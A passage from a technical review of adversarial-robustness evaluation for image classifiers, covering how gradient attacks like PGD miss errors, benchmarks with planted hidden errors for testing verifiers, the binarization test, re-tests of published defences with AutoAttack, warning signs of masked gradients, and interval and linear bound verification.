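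Training for verification does not fully explain the misses. Carlini and colleagues found large overestimates on a network with no defence. In the table of exact errors, PGD missed 12% of the vulnerable pictures on a network trained on PGD examples, compared with 11% at the same ε on the convolutional network trained with provable bounds.

PGD may even do better on verifiable networks than on others. If few units can switch within the ball, the network is nearly linear there, and on a linear two-class network a single signed step finds the worst picture. If so, the exact results would understate the problem on other networks. This argument is plausible but untested, because solvers can't finish on the networks where PGD would be expected to miss more. It may also be too simple, since Carlini and colleagues found the PGD-trained network much easier to verify than the standard one, even though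 the number of units that switched between a picture and its adversarial example was not significantly different.

It is harder to rule out that PGD misses errors only on small networks. The largest network that Tjeng and colleagues tested, a CIFAR-10 classifier with 107,496 units, gets 72.93% of the test pictures wrong without any attack. At ε = 8/255, PGD found errors on 76.52% of the pictures and the solver on at least 77.29%, so PGD missed at least 17% of the pictures that the network classifies correctly but that an attack can change. PGD's misses are therefore not limited to very small networks, but a network this inaccurate is a poor guide to the accurate ones that people use.

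These results refute the general rule that an image must be robust if a strong gradient attack fails on it, because counterexamples on small networks are enough to disprove it. They don't show how often attacks miss adversarial examples on large modern networks. Still, anyone who wants to rely on the rule for large networks needs a reason why misses should become rarer as networks grow.

Carlini and colleagues see small networks mainly as a way to screen defences. They argue that a defence that fails on a large dataset will probably also fail on a small one, where an exact solver can expose it. They do not claim that a defence that works on a small dataset will work on a large one. Their proof that adversarial training increased minimum distortion covers 35 searches on ten pictures, and they state that it gives no guarantee at a larger scale.

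## Networks trained to contain known errors

Exact solvers take too long on most networks. Experimenters can more quickly establish that a ball contains an error by training a network to misclassify one particular point in it, then running the network on that point to confirm the error. An attack that finds nothing in that ball has missed an error.

A planted error makes a ball unsafe, but a ball without one isn't necessarily safe, because the network may make other errors there. Researchers have used planted errors to catch verifiers that claim false proofs, which requires errors that attacks can't find. They have also used them to catch attacks too weak to test a defence, which requires errors that a decent attack should find.

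### Hiding an error from PGD

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024) created *SoundnessBench* to test verifiers, which are programs that try to prove a network robust. In the 2023 edition of an annual competition for these programs, Marabou reported proofs of robustness for every input in one set of problems. The proofs later turned out to be invalid, but no rival program had found an error that would contradict them. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) explain in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that the designers of this set had left out inputs on which PGD with 1,000 restarts found an error. The attack had failed on all the remaining inputs, so nobody knew whether the network was robust on them.

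Most verifiers run an attack before they attempt a proof, and stop if the attack finds an error. Zhou and colleagues therefore needed errors that attacks would miss, so that a verifier would try to prove a false claim.

Each network was trained on 20 inputs, each a list of 10, 25 or 75 random numbers between −1 and 1 with one of two labels assigned at random. For each of ten inputs, the planted error is a random point in the ball around it, chosen so that every number differs from the original by 98% to 100% of ε. The point therefore lies close to a corner of the ball.

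Training combined two objectives. The first was to misclassify each planted point by a small margin. Its loss did not reward a lead larger than 0.01 for the wrong class, because a larger lead made the error easier for attacks to find. The second was the ordinary adversarial training objective, with PGD on all 20 inputs.

These goals conflict, and training on fresh PGD examples in each round often undid what the network had learned from earlier ones. Zhou and colleagues therefore kept training on many recent PGD examples together. In a comparison on four network settings, this produced an average of about seven hidden errors out of ten, compared with none without it. Without the limit on the wrong class's lead, the average was below one.

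They then attacked every ball with PGD, using 1,000 restarts of 5,000 steps each, and with AutoAttack. All 260 planted points in the 26 networks were real errors, and 206 of them remained hidden after both attacks.

| Numbers per input | Networks | Planted errors | Still hidden after all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4 | 40 | 31 |
| 25 | 11 | 110 | 83 |
| 75 | 11 | 110 | 92 |

On ten of the networks, the attacks found no error near any of the 20 inputs. A tester would have reported 100% empirical robust accuracy for these networks after as many as five million PGD steps per input, although their true robust accuracy is at most 50%.

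### Why the attacks missed them

For two of the networks, Zhou and colleagues used PGD to search for the correctly classified point nearest to each planted point. The average distance was 0.00026 in a convolutional network with ε = 0.5 and 0.00073 in a small vision transformer (a network that processes an image as a sequence of patches) with ε = 0.2. PGD can miss closer points, so the true distances may be shorter.

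In the first network, each of the 25 numbers can vary over a range of 1. If an error region were a cube extending 0.00026 to either side of the planted point, it would fill about 10^−82 of the ball. This is only an illustration, since real error regions may stretch much further in some directions, but random sampling would have virtually no chance of finding a region of similar size.

A gradient could still guide an attack from far away to a tiny region. The second training goal makes this unlikely because it corrects the network wherever PGD goes, so an error can remain only if PGD's paths do not reach it. The margin also changes steeply near the errors. If the wrong class leads by 0.01 at a planted point and the lead vanishes within 0.00026, the margin changes at a rate of about 38, close to the slope of 40 in the one-dimensional notch. As in that example, the slope outside the steep region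 need not point towards the error.

The errors' position near corners does not explain why PGD missed them. PGD's signed steps tend to push each input number to its limit, so its runs often end near corners too. When an input has ten numbers, the ball has only 1,024 corners, about as many as PGD had restarts, yet PGD missed 31 of the 40 errors in such balls.

The ten-number notch, which random restarts had almost no chance of finding, came from a formula written to produce it. Zhou and colleagues produced similar errors by training ordinary types of network with a standard optimiser. Under the assumptions of the cryptographic result, planted backdoors are hidden from every feasible search. Zhou and colleagues do not claim this for their errors, and they expect that new attacks may find some of them.

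Verifiers that ran for 100 seconds per input rarely found the errors either. Zhou and colleagues tested four verifiers, some in more than one version. On the convolutional ReLU networks without pooling layers, none found more than 3.6% of the hidden errors on average. The highest average was 65%, on two networks with sigmoid units (which use a smooth S-shaped function instead of the ReLU). That average is misleading because the verifier found the only hidden error in one network but just three of the ten in the other.

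### How far the result carries over to ordinary networks

These 206 errors show that a trained network can contain an adversarial example that even attacks much stronger than testers normally run fail to find, but not how often this happens by accident. The networks only had to memorise 20 random inputs with random labels, so there was no pattern to learn, and the training was designed to keep the errors in place. The largest inputs had 75 numbers, compared with 784 for an MNIST image.

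The share of errors that stayed hidden did not fall as the inputs grew. It was 75% for inputs of 25 numbers and 84% for inputs of 75, and the sigmoid networks account for all of that difference. Larger inputs leave more room for small error regions, so errors may be no harder to hide in networks that classify images, but Zhou and colleagues did not test this.

One comparison suggests that errors this well hidden do not form easily. When each round of training used only the errors PGD had just found, as ordinary adversarial training does, none of the planted errors stayed hidden. But those errors had to be at points chosen in advance, whereas an ordinary network can err anywhere in the ball. Ordinary adversarial training also carries out half of the procedure used to hide errors, since it removes the errors that PGD finds and leaves the rest.

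No attack found an accidental error near any of the 260 inputs without a planted one (ten per network). But on seven of the nine types of network, no verifier without a known fault proved robustness for even half of these inputs. The undecided balls may contain accidental errors, which nobody has a way to count.

### False proofs

Planted errors exposed faulty verifiers. One of the networks contained an average-pooling layer, which replaces each small patch of values with its average, and hidden errors for nine inputs. The verifier α,β-CROWN wrongly certified all nine inputs as robust when it split the problem by unit, and six when it split by input range. NeuralSAT wrongly certified nine and three, respectively. The 2023 version of Marabou wrongly certified 29 of 30 inputs on three other networks.

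Zhou and colleagues traced the average-pooling errors to auto_LiRPA, a library that computes bounds on a network's outputs. The library treated every pooling window as moving by its own width. In these networks the window moved by a different distance, so the library computed bounds for the wrong calculation and gave no warning. Its developers used the planted errors to find and fix the fault. The Marabou team suspected a problem in how their program worked with an outside solver, but the exact cause remains unknown.

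α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT made the same mistake because both use auto_LiRPA. The competition had relied on comparing verifiers with one another, and two programs that share a library can agree on a false proof.

A verifier can also be faulty and still pass. Zhou and colleagues deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by shrinking the ball they analysed and the bounds inside the network to match. A reduction of just over 2% excludes every planted point, since each lies at 98% of ε or more. Yet on the four networks they tried, neither verifier produced a false proof until the reduction reached at least 26%. Smaller reductions presumably went undetected because the verifiers still could not finish a proof in time.

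The 2025 competition included a version of the benchmark with 50 inputs, all of which had an error in the ball. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, whose team had proposed the benchmark, found all 50 errors. Some searches can therefore find hidden errors, although these networks used only simple, widely supported layers. NeuralSAT found 30 errors and claimed to prove that 12 inputs had none, while CORA, a third verifier, found no errors and claimed 18 such proofs.

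The organisers scored these claims in two ways. When they required a counterexample to break the specification exactly on their own machine, the 12 and 18 false proofs counted as correct. When they allowed a tolerance of one millionth, the same proofs counted as wrong, and NeuralSAT's points on this benchmark fell from 420 to −1,500. The organisers had noticed that rounding can make the same input an error on one machine and not on another, so a planted error with a very small lead is certain only for a stated machine and arithmetic.

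In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe a compromise in which a verifier that reports such a borderline error gets full points, but the organisers no longer use the error to mark another verifier's proof as wrong. Rounding can also hide errors from verifiers altogether. *No Soundness in the Real World* (2025) showed this with planted backdoors that every verifier it tested missed.

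Known answers can also come from a formula instead of training. Kaulen and colleagues describe a set of 100 networks that encode random 3-SAT problems, much as in the NP-completeness proof, and half of these problems have a solution. When checked against the known answers, one verifier had 33 wrong results, while three others solved all 100 correctly. *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances* (2026) uses inputs whose robustness is known without running a verifier. Work on that benchmark revealed a fault in how one verifier handled conditions joined by "or", which occur in robustness problems with several classes because any wrong class counts as an error.

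### Errors that an attack should find

Zimmermann and colleagues introduced the binarization test in *Increasing Confidence in Adversarial Robustness Evaluations*. It uses planted errors to check attacks that have already failed against a defence. For each test picture, the tester builds a network as similar as possible to the defended one, gives it a known error, and runs the same attack again.

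1. Draw many random points from a slightly smaller ball around the picture (usually 999), and one point from a corner of the full ball.
2. Run all of them through the defended network up to its last layer, and record the values that this layer receives.
3. Train a new last layer with two classes, which puts the corner point in one class and the picture and the inner points in the other. If it can't separate them perfectly, skip the picture.
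4. Run the original attack on the new network. The corner point is a known adversarial example, so an attack that fails has missed an error.
5. Try about as many random points from the ball as the attack used steps, to see whether the error was too easy to find.

An attack's score is the share of pictures on which it succeeds, and Zimmermann and colleagues required a score of at least 0.95 to pass. They applied the test to 13 published defences, using 512 CIFAR-10 pictures for each. The attacks from 11 of the original evaluations failed the test.

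Two of the defences had never been broken before. On one of them, the original attack scored 0.04, so it missed a known error on 96% of the pictures. The cause was a programming mistake that let the network's normalisation statistics change during the attack. After Zimmermann and colleagues corrected this and raised the number of steps from 20 to 75, the attack scored 1.0. The defence's accuracy under attack fell from the published 60.15% to at most 1%.

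The other defence is designed to detect and reject adversarial examples, so an attack has to fool the classifier and get past the detector. An attack that ignores the detector might still pass the ordinary test, because the detector was tuned for a different task and may reject very little. Zimmermann and colleagues therefore added an inverted test, in which the attack must find an error that the detector flags. The published attack scored 0.26 on the ordinary test and 0.63 on the inverted one. An attack that took the detector into account scored 0.99 and reduced accuracy from 99% to below 12%.

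The score can separate strong attacks from weaker ones, as a third defence shows. The original PGD attack had left this defence with 32.32% accuracy, Auto-PGD left 8.16%, and FAB, an attack that searches for the nearest error, left 0.71%. Zimmermann and colleagues made the test harder by moving the new network's decision boundary closer to the planted point, which shrinks the region of error. The scores of the two PGD attacks fell, but FAB still found an error every time.

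### What a pass proves

A low score proves that the attack misses errors in a network very similar to the defended one. It does not prove that the defence is weak, although all 13 defences turned out to be much weaker than their original evaluations had suggested. An attack can also fail the test and still break the defence, as the improved attacks did for four of the 13, so even stronger attacks on those four may exist.

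A pass proves less than a failure, because two of the original evaluations passed despite serious flaws. In one, the researchers ran a sound attack with the wrong labels. It tried to move each picture away from the class the network predicted instead of the correct class, so when the network was already wrong, the attack sometimes corrected the mistake. The new two-class network classifies every original picture correctly, so the test cannot reveal this flaw. In the other evaluation, the planted errors were too easy to find, and random sampling found them more than 75% of the time.

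The tester also controls how hard the test is. Zimmermann and colleagues recommend starting with the hardest settings and relaxing them until the attack nearly always succeeds. If random search then does about as well, the attack has failed the test. This comparison is necessary because almost any attack would otherwise pass at some setting. But beating random search is weak evidence that an attack is good, because an attack can do much better than random search and still miss most of the errors that matter.

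The binarization test also replaces the defended network's last layer, which may remove the network's original errors. On one of the networks that Zhou and colleagues trained, PGD with 1,000 restarts could pass the test by finding the new error near the corner and still miss the error they had hidden in the original network.

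## Published defences re-tested with stronger attacks

The binarization test runs an attack on an altered copy of a defended network. Researchers can also re-attack the published network with a better search of the same perturbation ball. If accuracy falls, the original evaluation overestimated robustness by at least that much. In most of the cases below, the attacker could easily compute the network's gradients, but the original search still missed adversarial examples.

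### Adversarial logit pairing

Kannan and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarial Logit Pairing*, tried to defend classifiers for ImageNet, a collection of more than a million photographs in 1,000 classes. Adversarial training was hard to make work at that scale. Their method adds a penalty to it. "Logits" is another name for the scores f, and the penalty is the distance between a picture's scores before and after an attack:

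$$L_{\text{adv}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \lVert f(x_i) - f(x_i') \rVert$$

The first term is the usual loss on original and attacked pictures, x′ is the picture that PGD produces from x, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. A network that gives both pictures the same scores also gives them the same label. Kannan and colleagues reported 27.9% accuracy under PGD with full access to the network, up from 1.5% for the best earlier defence. The attack was targeted, meaning it tried to make the network give each picture one chosen wrong label.

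In *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing*, Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye (2018) used the same kind of attack as the original test but ran it for many more steps. Accuracy fell to 0.6%, so the original test had missed errors on about 27 of every 100 pictures. They also plotted the loss around individual pictures and found that the surface was bumpier than an undefended network's and that the loss sometimes dipped close to the picture, which slowed the attack but didn't stop it.

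The penalty measures the scores only at the pictures that PGD reaches during training. Training can lower it by keeping the network's scores steady throughout the ball, or by making PGD end at a harmless picture. All training on PGD examples has this weakness, but Engstrom and colleagues pointed out that logit pairing is even further from a search for the worst case, because it trains on a mixture of original and attacked pictures and uses attacks that push pictures toward a chosen class instead of seeking the highest loss in the ball.

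Kannan and colleagues also proposed a variant, clean logit pairing, that takes less computation because it needs no attack during training. It trains the network to give similar scores to randomly paired, unperturbed pictures. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning* (2019), a review of attacks and defences, calls its apparent success surprising, because the two pictures often belong to different classes. A related method, logit squeezing, penalises large scores directly. A network can reduce either penalty by shrinking all its scores by the same factor, without changing any of its answers.

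Mosbach and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, ran PGD with many restarts and many combinations of step size and number of steps. They concluded that clean logit pairing and logit squeezing made adversarial examples harder to find without making the network robust. Adversarial logit pairing seemed to give some robustness in their smaller experiments, though less than its inventors had claimed. The PGD results depended heavily on the attack settings, which a tester might not have varied.

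### Single-step training and TRADES

Training on PGD examples is slow because each example takes many gradient computations. FGSM needs only one, and in *Fast is better than free* (2020) Wong, Rice and Kolter showed that training on FGSM examples from random starting points can work nearly as well. But they also saw training runs in which accuracy under PGD dropped to around zero within a short stretch of training, while the network still resisted the single-step attack it was training on. Researchers call this catastrophic overfitting.

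FGSM takes a single large step, so it tests only one point, usually at the edge of the ball, and the network can pass by classifying that point correctly. PGD takes smaller steps, which can follow a sharply curving loss to errors elsewhere in the ball. Testing with PGD therefore reveals the collapse in robustness at once, while the network still looks robust to a tester who reuses FGSM.

Stopping training before a collapse avoids the problem. Wong and colleagues reported 46.06% accuracy for a CIFAR-10 network trained this way. Croce and Hein later lowered it to 43.21%, a drop no larger than for many networks trained with PGD.

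TRADES, another form of adversarial training, has a less visible version of the problem. Its training loss is the ordinary loss on the original picture plus a term, weighted by β, that penalises differences between the network's outputs on that picture and on a perturbed one. *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES* (Li, Liang and colleagues, 2024) reports that some training runs produced networks with far higher accuracy under ten-step PGD than under AutoAttack, and attributes the gap to gradient masking.

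The gap appeared only in some runs. It was more likely with small batches, a low β, a high learning rate or more classes, and some affected networks recovered later in training. Croce and Hein lowered the accuracy of the best-known TRADES network for CIFAR-10 only from 56.43% to 53.08%, so that network shows no such failure. A re-test of one network is therefore weak evidence about another trained with the same method under different settings.

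### AutoAttack

Mosbach and colleagues had to search for good PGD settings for each network. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack to remove that step. It runs four attacks with fixed settings and counts the defence as failing on an image if any of them succeeds.

| Attack | How it searches | Effort per picture |
|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD on cross-entropy | raises the loss within the ball | 1 run of 100 steps |
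| Auto-PGD on a rescaled margin | aims at one wrong class at a time | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| FAB | looks for the nearest error of each wrong class | 9 runs of 100 steps |
| Square Attack | tries random changes, using only the scores | 1 run of 5,000 queries |

The nine wrong classes are those with the highest scores on the original picture. For a target class t, the second attack raises

$$\frac{f_t - f_y}{f_{(1)} - \tfrac{1}{2}\left(f_{(3)} + f_{(4)}\right)}$$

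where f₍ₖ₎ is the k-th highest score. Like the untargeted version, this loss does not depend on the scale of the scores. The fourth-highest score is there to keep the loss from becoming constant. If the divisor were f₍₁₎ − f₍₃₎, the correct class had the highest score and the target had the third highest, the fraction would always be −1 and its gradient would be zero.

FAB also uses gradients, but it estimates where the boundary between two classes lies and tries to reach it with the smallest change. Square Attack changes square patches of the image at random and keeps a change if it brings the image closer to being misclassified. It never computes a gradient, so flat or misleading gradients don't affect it.

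Croce and Hein's results show that relying on one attack can make one of the weakest networks in their study look like one of the strongest. A CIFAR-10 network with a published accuracy of 31.4% kept 89.48% accuracy under Auto-PGD with cross-entropy. With the untargeted form of the rescaled margin and five restarts, its accuracy fell to 0.49%, and the targeted form reduced it to zero.

Another CIFAR-10 network used an activation function called k-winners-take-all, which keeps only the largest values in a layer and sets the rest to zero, so the scores jump as the picture changes. FAB found no errors on this network. Its published accuracy was 52.4%, but the best gradient attack left accuracy at 32.34%, Square Attack at 20.44%, and the four attacks together at 18.50%. On a third network, Auto-PGD on the rescaled margin was stronger than Square Attack, leaving accuracy at 0.53% compared with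 71.43%.

Across all the deterministic networks, Auto-PGD on the rescaled margin was the most reliable of AutoAttack's four attacks. The robust accuracy it measured was never more than 12 percentage points above the lowest measured by any of the four. The largest gap was 89 points for Auto-PGD on cross-entropy, 70 for Square Attack and 59 for FAB. Even attacks with similar results can succeed on different images. One CIFAR-10 network kept 29.10% accuracy under FAB and 29.73% under Auto-PGD on the rescaled margin, but only 26.93% under the four attacks combined.

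Croce and Hein tested 49 deterministic networks with AutoAttack, and 48 had lower accuracy than their original papers reported. The typical drop was about four percentage points, but 13 networks lost more than 10 points, and eight of those lost more than 30. The largest drop was for an MNIST network, which fell from 64.25% to zero. For the one exception, the original researchers had used a form of PGD with 180 restarts of 200 steps, or 36,000 steps per image. That attack reduced accuracy to 52.81%, and AutoAttack reduced it to 52.84% with 1,900 gradient steps and 5,000 queries.

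That exception also shows that AutoAttack missed at least a few errors, and later attacks have found many more on some networks. RobustBench lists a robust accuracy of 7.40% for the k-winners-take-all network, after one run of Auto-PGD and 30 restarts of Square Attack. Another entry lost about three more points after a change to the gradient computation that AutoAttack does not make. BaB-Attack, which searches activation patterns, found adversarial examples for individual images that had survived AutoAttack. These results support Croce and Hein's description of AutoAttack as a minimum test for new defences.

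AutoAttack can also fail if the tester runs it on the classifier without the defence. *DRIFT* (Guesmi and Shafique, 2025) compared several ImageNet defences at ε = 4/255, first against an attacker who knew the classifier but ignored the defence, then against one who took the defence into account. DiffPure, which uses an image-generating model to clean up each picture before classification, kept 67.01% accuracy on one network in the first test, under AutoAttack, and 40.93% in the second, where the attacker averaged gradients over the defence's randomness. Guesmi and Shafique didn't have enough memory to compute the complete gradient through the cleaning process, so an attacker with more memory might lower this figure further.

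### Warning signs of masked gradients

A tester who suspects a misleading search can look for signs of one. Athalye and colleagues list five:

- A single-step attack succeeds more often than one with many steps.
- An attack without access to the network's gradients does better than one with access.
- An attack with no limit on the perturbation still fails on some pictures.
- Random sampling, with 100,000 points or more, finds errors where the gradient attack finds none.
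- A larger perturbation ball does not give the attack more successes.

Each sign shows that the attack's search failed, because a working attack should do at least as well when it has more information, more steps or a larger perturbation bound. The absence of these signs is much weaker evidence that the search succeeded. For example, 100,000 points sampled at random from the ball will usually miss an error region that fills a millionth of it.

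The classifier in the ten-number example has an error within the original ball (ε = 1) that a gradient search almost never finds, yet it shows none of the five signs. One-step and many-step gradient attacks both move away from the notch, as does a random search that keeps only changes that lower the margin. The errors fill about 10⁻¹⁶ of the ball, far too little for random sampling to find. If ε rises to 1.1, the attack can move one number to −1.1, where the margin reaches zero. A larger ball therefore helps the attack, and an unlimited attack always succeeds.

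Athalye and colleagues warned that their five checks for masked gradients might not catch every case, but many later papers treated passing them as proof that a defence was sound. In *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022), Popovic and colleagues gave a counterexample, a defence that injects random noise into the network. It passed all five checks, although masked gradients were the main source of its apparent robustness.

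Athalye and colleagues found no obfuscated gradients in the CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues had trained on PGD examples, and noted that its creators had already run all five checks for the problem. The network's reported accuracy was 47.04%, and AutoAttack later lowered it to 44.04%. The checks were useful because they correctly separated this network from defences that fell to zero, but they did not reveal that its accuracy was overstated by three points.

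Pintor and colleagues' six indicators can detect an early stop or a discarded error that the five signs would miss, but they have the same limit, as the one-dimensional notch showed. Both lists are more useful for explaining why an attack failed than for establishing that there was no adversarial example to find.

### Agreement between different attacks

A gradient attack and a gradient-free attack can leave similar accuracy even when the gradients are far from sound. Croce and Hein's measurements include five CIFAR-10 networks for which this was the case, trained with four different forms of adversarial training.

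| Training method | Published accuracy | Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feature scattering | 60.6% | 64.42% | 59.12% | 36.64% |
| Adversarial interpolation | 68.7% | 71.40% | 66.88% | 36.45% |
| Sensible adversarial learning | 57.23% | 56.64% | 61.30% | 34.22% |
| Bilateral training, first network | 58.6% | 59.09% | 64.22% | 29.35% |
| Bilateral training, second network | 66.9% | 69.62% | 66.77% | 26.93% |

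On every network, the gradient attack on cross-entropy and the gradient-free Square Attack gave robust accuracies within six points of each other and of the published figure. AutoAttack gave an accuracy at least 22 points below both. On the sensible-learning network and the first bilateral network, Square Attack was weaker than the gradient attack, so the second warning sign, a gradient-free attack beating a gradient attack, was absent. The tester would have had two independent kinds of evidence for a figure nearly double the one AutoAttack gave.

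Most of the difference came from the attack's objective. On the second bilateral network, Auto-PGD left 36.58% accuracy when it attacked the rescaled margin and 29.73% when it targeted each wrong class in turn. The network had useful gradients, but attacks using cross-entropy exploited them poorly. Square Attack's result agreed with the weaker one because random search over thousands of pixels is itself inefficient. Square Attack also left about eight points more accuracy than the gradient attacks on the PGD-trained network of Mądry and colleagues, where cross-entropy worked well.

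In *Adversarial Robustness of Kernel Machines*, Yadav, Ghosh and colleagues (2026) report that kernel machines, which score a picture by its similarity to each training picture, are often more robust than neural networks. They used this sort of comparison to check for gradient masking, testing both PGD and SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from a model's outputs. SPSA shifts all the pixels at once by small random amounts, once in each direction, and records how the loss changes. They averaged 16 of these estimates per step for most models and 32 for some.

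Yadav and colleagues concluded that there was no gradient masking because SPSA did worse than PGD on nearly every kind of classifier. On one kernel machine for Fashion-MNIST, at ε = 8/255, accuracy was 78.63% under SPSA and 66.33% under PGD. On a set of handwritten digits, at ε = 32/255, it was 89.17% under SPSA and 61.80% under PGD. SPSA therefore missed errors on at least 27 of every 100 digits, and a search this weak would usually do worse than PGD even if PGD had missed errors too.

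SPSA is so weak here because its gradient estimates are very noisy. For a 784-pixel image and a perfectly linear loss, the average of 16 random estimates has a cosine similarity of only about 0.14 with the true gradient, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is no relation. Comparing SPSA with the gradient attack rules out masking so severe that a very noisy estimate works better than the real gradient.

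SPSA lowered accuracy substantially further than the gradient attacks in one case, classifiers that approximate a Laplacian kernel with random wave-like features. Yadav and colleagues attribute this to how the classifier draws its wave frequencies, some of which are extremely high. These high frequencies add fine ripples to the loss, and the gradient at a single point follows the ripples. The researchers warn against taking the high accuracy of these classifiers under gradient attacks at face value.

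A better test of the other kernel machines would use a different attack objective. All the image attacks on them used cross-entropy, the loss that failed on the five networks in the table. One of these kernel machines kept 73.4% accuracy on a dataset of Japanese characters at ε = 40/255, compared with 28.0% for an adversarially trained neural network. That gap may be real, but nobody has yet tested it by attacking the margin of each wrong class in turn.

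Agreement between attacks is even weaker evidence of robustness when all the attacks use gradients. Chaudhary and Doppalpudi (2025), in *Efficient Adversarial Malware Defense via Trust-Based Raw Override and Confidence-Adaptive Bit-Depth Reduction*, defended a malware detector by rounding its input more coarsely when the detector was uncertain. Several types of attack succeeded 31% to 37% of the time, and Chaudhary and Doppalpudi took this consistency as a sign of "genuine robustness". But the attacks were FGSM, three forms of PGD and Carlini–Wagner, which all follow gradients, so a defence that disrupts gradients can weaken them all together.

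Chaudhary and Doppalpudi themselves suggest that the rounding disrupts gradients and that this explains the defence's strong results against Carlini–Wagner. They did let gradients pass through the rounding step by treating it as if it were absent, which removes the most obvious obstacle. An attack that used only the detector's outputs would have tested whether other obstacles remained.

A failed transfer attack, which tries adversarial examples from one network on another, is also ambiguous. *Fluently Lying* (Kang and Baek, 2026) studied a detector that finds objects in photographs with a spiking neural network, whose units send brief pulses instead of continuous values. The detector was not robust, since ten-step PGD reduced its accuracy score from 0.528 to 0.042. Oddly, a stronger attack, Auto-PGD with 100 steps, reduced the score slightly less, to 0.056.

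Kang and Baek argued that masked gradients could not explain this, partly because transfer attacks from other detectors had no effect. That result excludes errors that several detectors share, but not errors peculiar to this one. They acknowledge that they ran neither a query-based attack nor the full AutoAttack.

Their own measurements also show one of the five warning signs. Ten-step PGD, used here to make detections disappear, removed 75.4% of them at ε = 2/255 but only 29.0% at ε = 8/255, although the larger ball contains the smaller one. Auto-PGD removed 89.0% at the larger size, so ten-step PGD had left many detections that could have been removed. The odd result for accuracy may have a simpler cause, because neither attack was designed to lower the accuracy score directly.

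### Finite differences and loss plots

Some researchers check the gradient itself by moving the picture a tiny distance in some direction and comparing the change in the loss with the change that the gradient predicts. A mismatch shows that the gradient is wrong or missing, while a match shows that it is correct at that picture. In the one-dimensional notch example, the gradient at the original input passes this check, but following it moves the search away from the error.

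Guesmi and Shafique used the check on their own defence, DRIFT, which randomly applies small filters to a picture before classification. They trained the filters so that the gradients through them point in different directions, so an attacker who averages over the filters gets little guidance. This is close to the definition of gradient masking, but Guesmi and Shafique distinguish it from masking because every filter has a usable derivative.

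The median length of the gradient was 1.67, neither vanishing nor exploding. In 10 random directions per picture, the median mismatch between predicted and measured slopes was between 0.005 and 0.008, which they took as evidence of informative gradients. Whether that is small depends on the slopes. A standard input for the network they tested has 224 × 224 pixels in three colours, or 150,528 numbers. Along a random direction of length 1, the typical slope is then

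$$\frac{1.67}{\sqrt{150{,}528}} \approx 0.004$$

The mismatch was therefore at least as large as the slopes that the gradient was supposed to predict. Part of it may have arisen because they computed the gradient as if the filters were absent. A more demanding test would check the slope along the gradient's direction, where it should be 1.67.

They also plotted the loss along two random directions and found a smooth, almost flat surface. Each axis extended a straight-line distance of 3/255 from the picture, spread over all 150,528 input values. A corner of the ball at ε = 4/255 is about 500 times as far away. The plot rules out sudden jumps very close to the picture, but nearly all of an attack takes place farther away.

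The attack results are better evidence for DRIFT than either check. AutoAttack, using gradients averaged over the filters, left four ImageNet networks with between 47.97% and 54.90% accuracy. Accuracy was higher, up to 61.23%, when the attacker treated the filters as absent, so the attack with this extra approximation was weaker. These figures are upper bounds on worst-case accuracy, and no independent re-test of the defence has lowered or confirmed them.

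### Which defences get re-tested

Researchers tend to re-test defences whose results look too good, so the failure rate among re-tests can be much higher than among defences in general. Suppose 20 of 100 published defences are much less robust than reported. If researchers re-test 15 of those and 5 of the others, 75% of the re-tests will expose a serious overestimate, although only 20% of the defences have one. The case of adversarial logit pairing shows that a large, widely noticed claim can be badly wrong, but not how common such claims are.

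Athalye and colleagues reduced selection bias by choosing their nine defences with a fixed rule instead of picking ones they suspected were weak. They found obfuscated gradients in seven, but the result covers only one conference in 2018, before most researchers knew how to look for such gradients.

Croce and Hein's sample is broader, with more than 50 networks from 35 papers, including randomised defences. About 27% of the 49 deterministic networks lost more than 10 points, though the networks are not all independent because some papers contributed several. Several researchers did not reply or could not supply a network or code, and their defences may have been better or worse than those tested.

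The other 36 deterministic networks lost 10 points or less, though AutoAttack may have missed some of the same errors as the original tests.

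## Attack results beside certified bounds

A stronger attack can lower a network's measured robust accuracy, but it cannot show how much further a better attack would lower it. A proof method gives a lower bound on the true robust accuracy. When a network is too large for an exact solver, researchers either compute bounds on its scores that hold throughout the ball or replace it with an averaged version that is easier to analyse. If the certified accuracy and the accuracy under attack are for the same network, the true robust accuracy lies between them.

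### Interval and linear bounds

A network with two inputs and two ReLU units is enough to show how the bounds work. Both inputs are 0 originally and can move by up to ε = 1 in either direction. The margin is

$$m = 3.5 - r(x_1 + x_2) - r(x_1 - x_2)$$

where r is the ReLU function. The margin is 3.5 at the original input and never falls below 1.5 in the ball, so the network is robust there.

Interval bound propagation carries a lower and an upper limit through the network, one layer at a time:

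1. Each input lies between −1 and 1.
2. The sum x₁ + x₂ and the difference x₁ − x₂ each lie between −2 and 2.
3. Each ReLU output lies between 0 and 2.
4. The margin is at least 3.5 − 2 − 2 = −0.5.

A negative lower limit proves neither robustness nor vulnerability. The limit here is too low because step 4 assumes that both units can output 2 at the same time, but the first does so only at x₁ = 1, x₂ = 1 and the second only at x₁ = 1, x₂ = −1. Intervals don't capture the units' dependence on the same inputs.

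A linear relaxation keeps some of this information. If a ReLU's input z can run from l (below zero) to u (above zero), its output never rises above the straight line that joins its values at the two ends:

$$r(z) \le \frac{u\,(z-l)}{u-l}$$

With l = −2 and u = 2, the line is 0.5z + 1. Substituting it for both units gives

$$m \ge 3.5 - \bigl(0.5(x_1+x_2)+1\bigr) - \bigl(0.5(x_1-x_2)+1\bigr) = 1.5 - x_1$$

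The two x₂ terms cancel. Since x₁ is at most 1, the margin is at least 0.5, which proves that the network is robust.

In a deeper network, the verifier substitutes lines layer by layer until it has a bound in terms of the pixels alone, as *FocusBranch* describes. This bound is linear, so its lowest value over the ball is easy to calculate. The verifier has to repeat this for each intermediate layer, because each unit's line depends on that unit's l and u. Li and colleagues report that the computation grows with the square of the layer width for intervals and with its cube for linear bounds.

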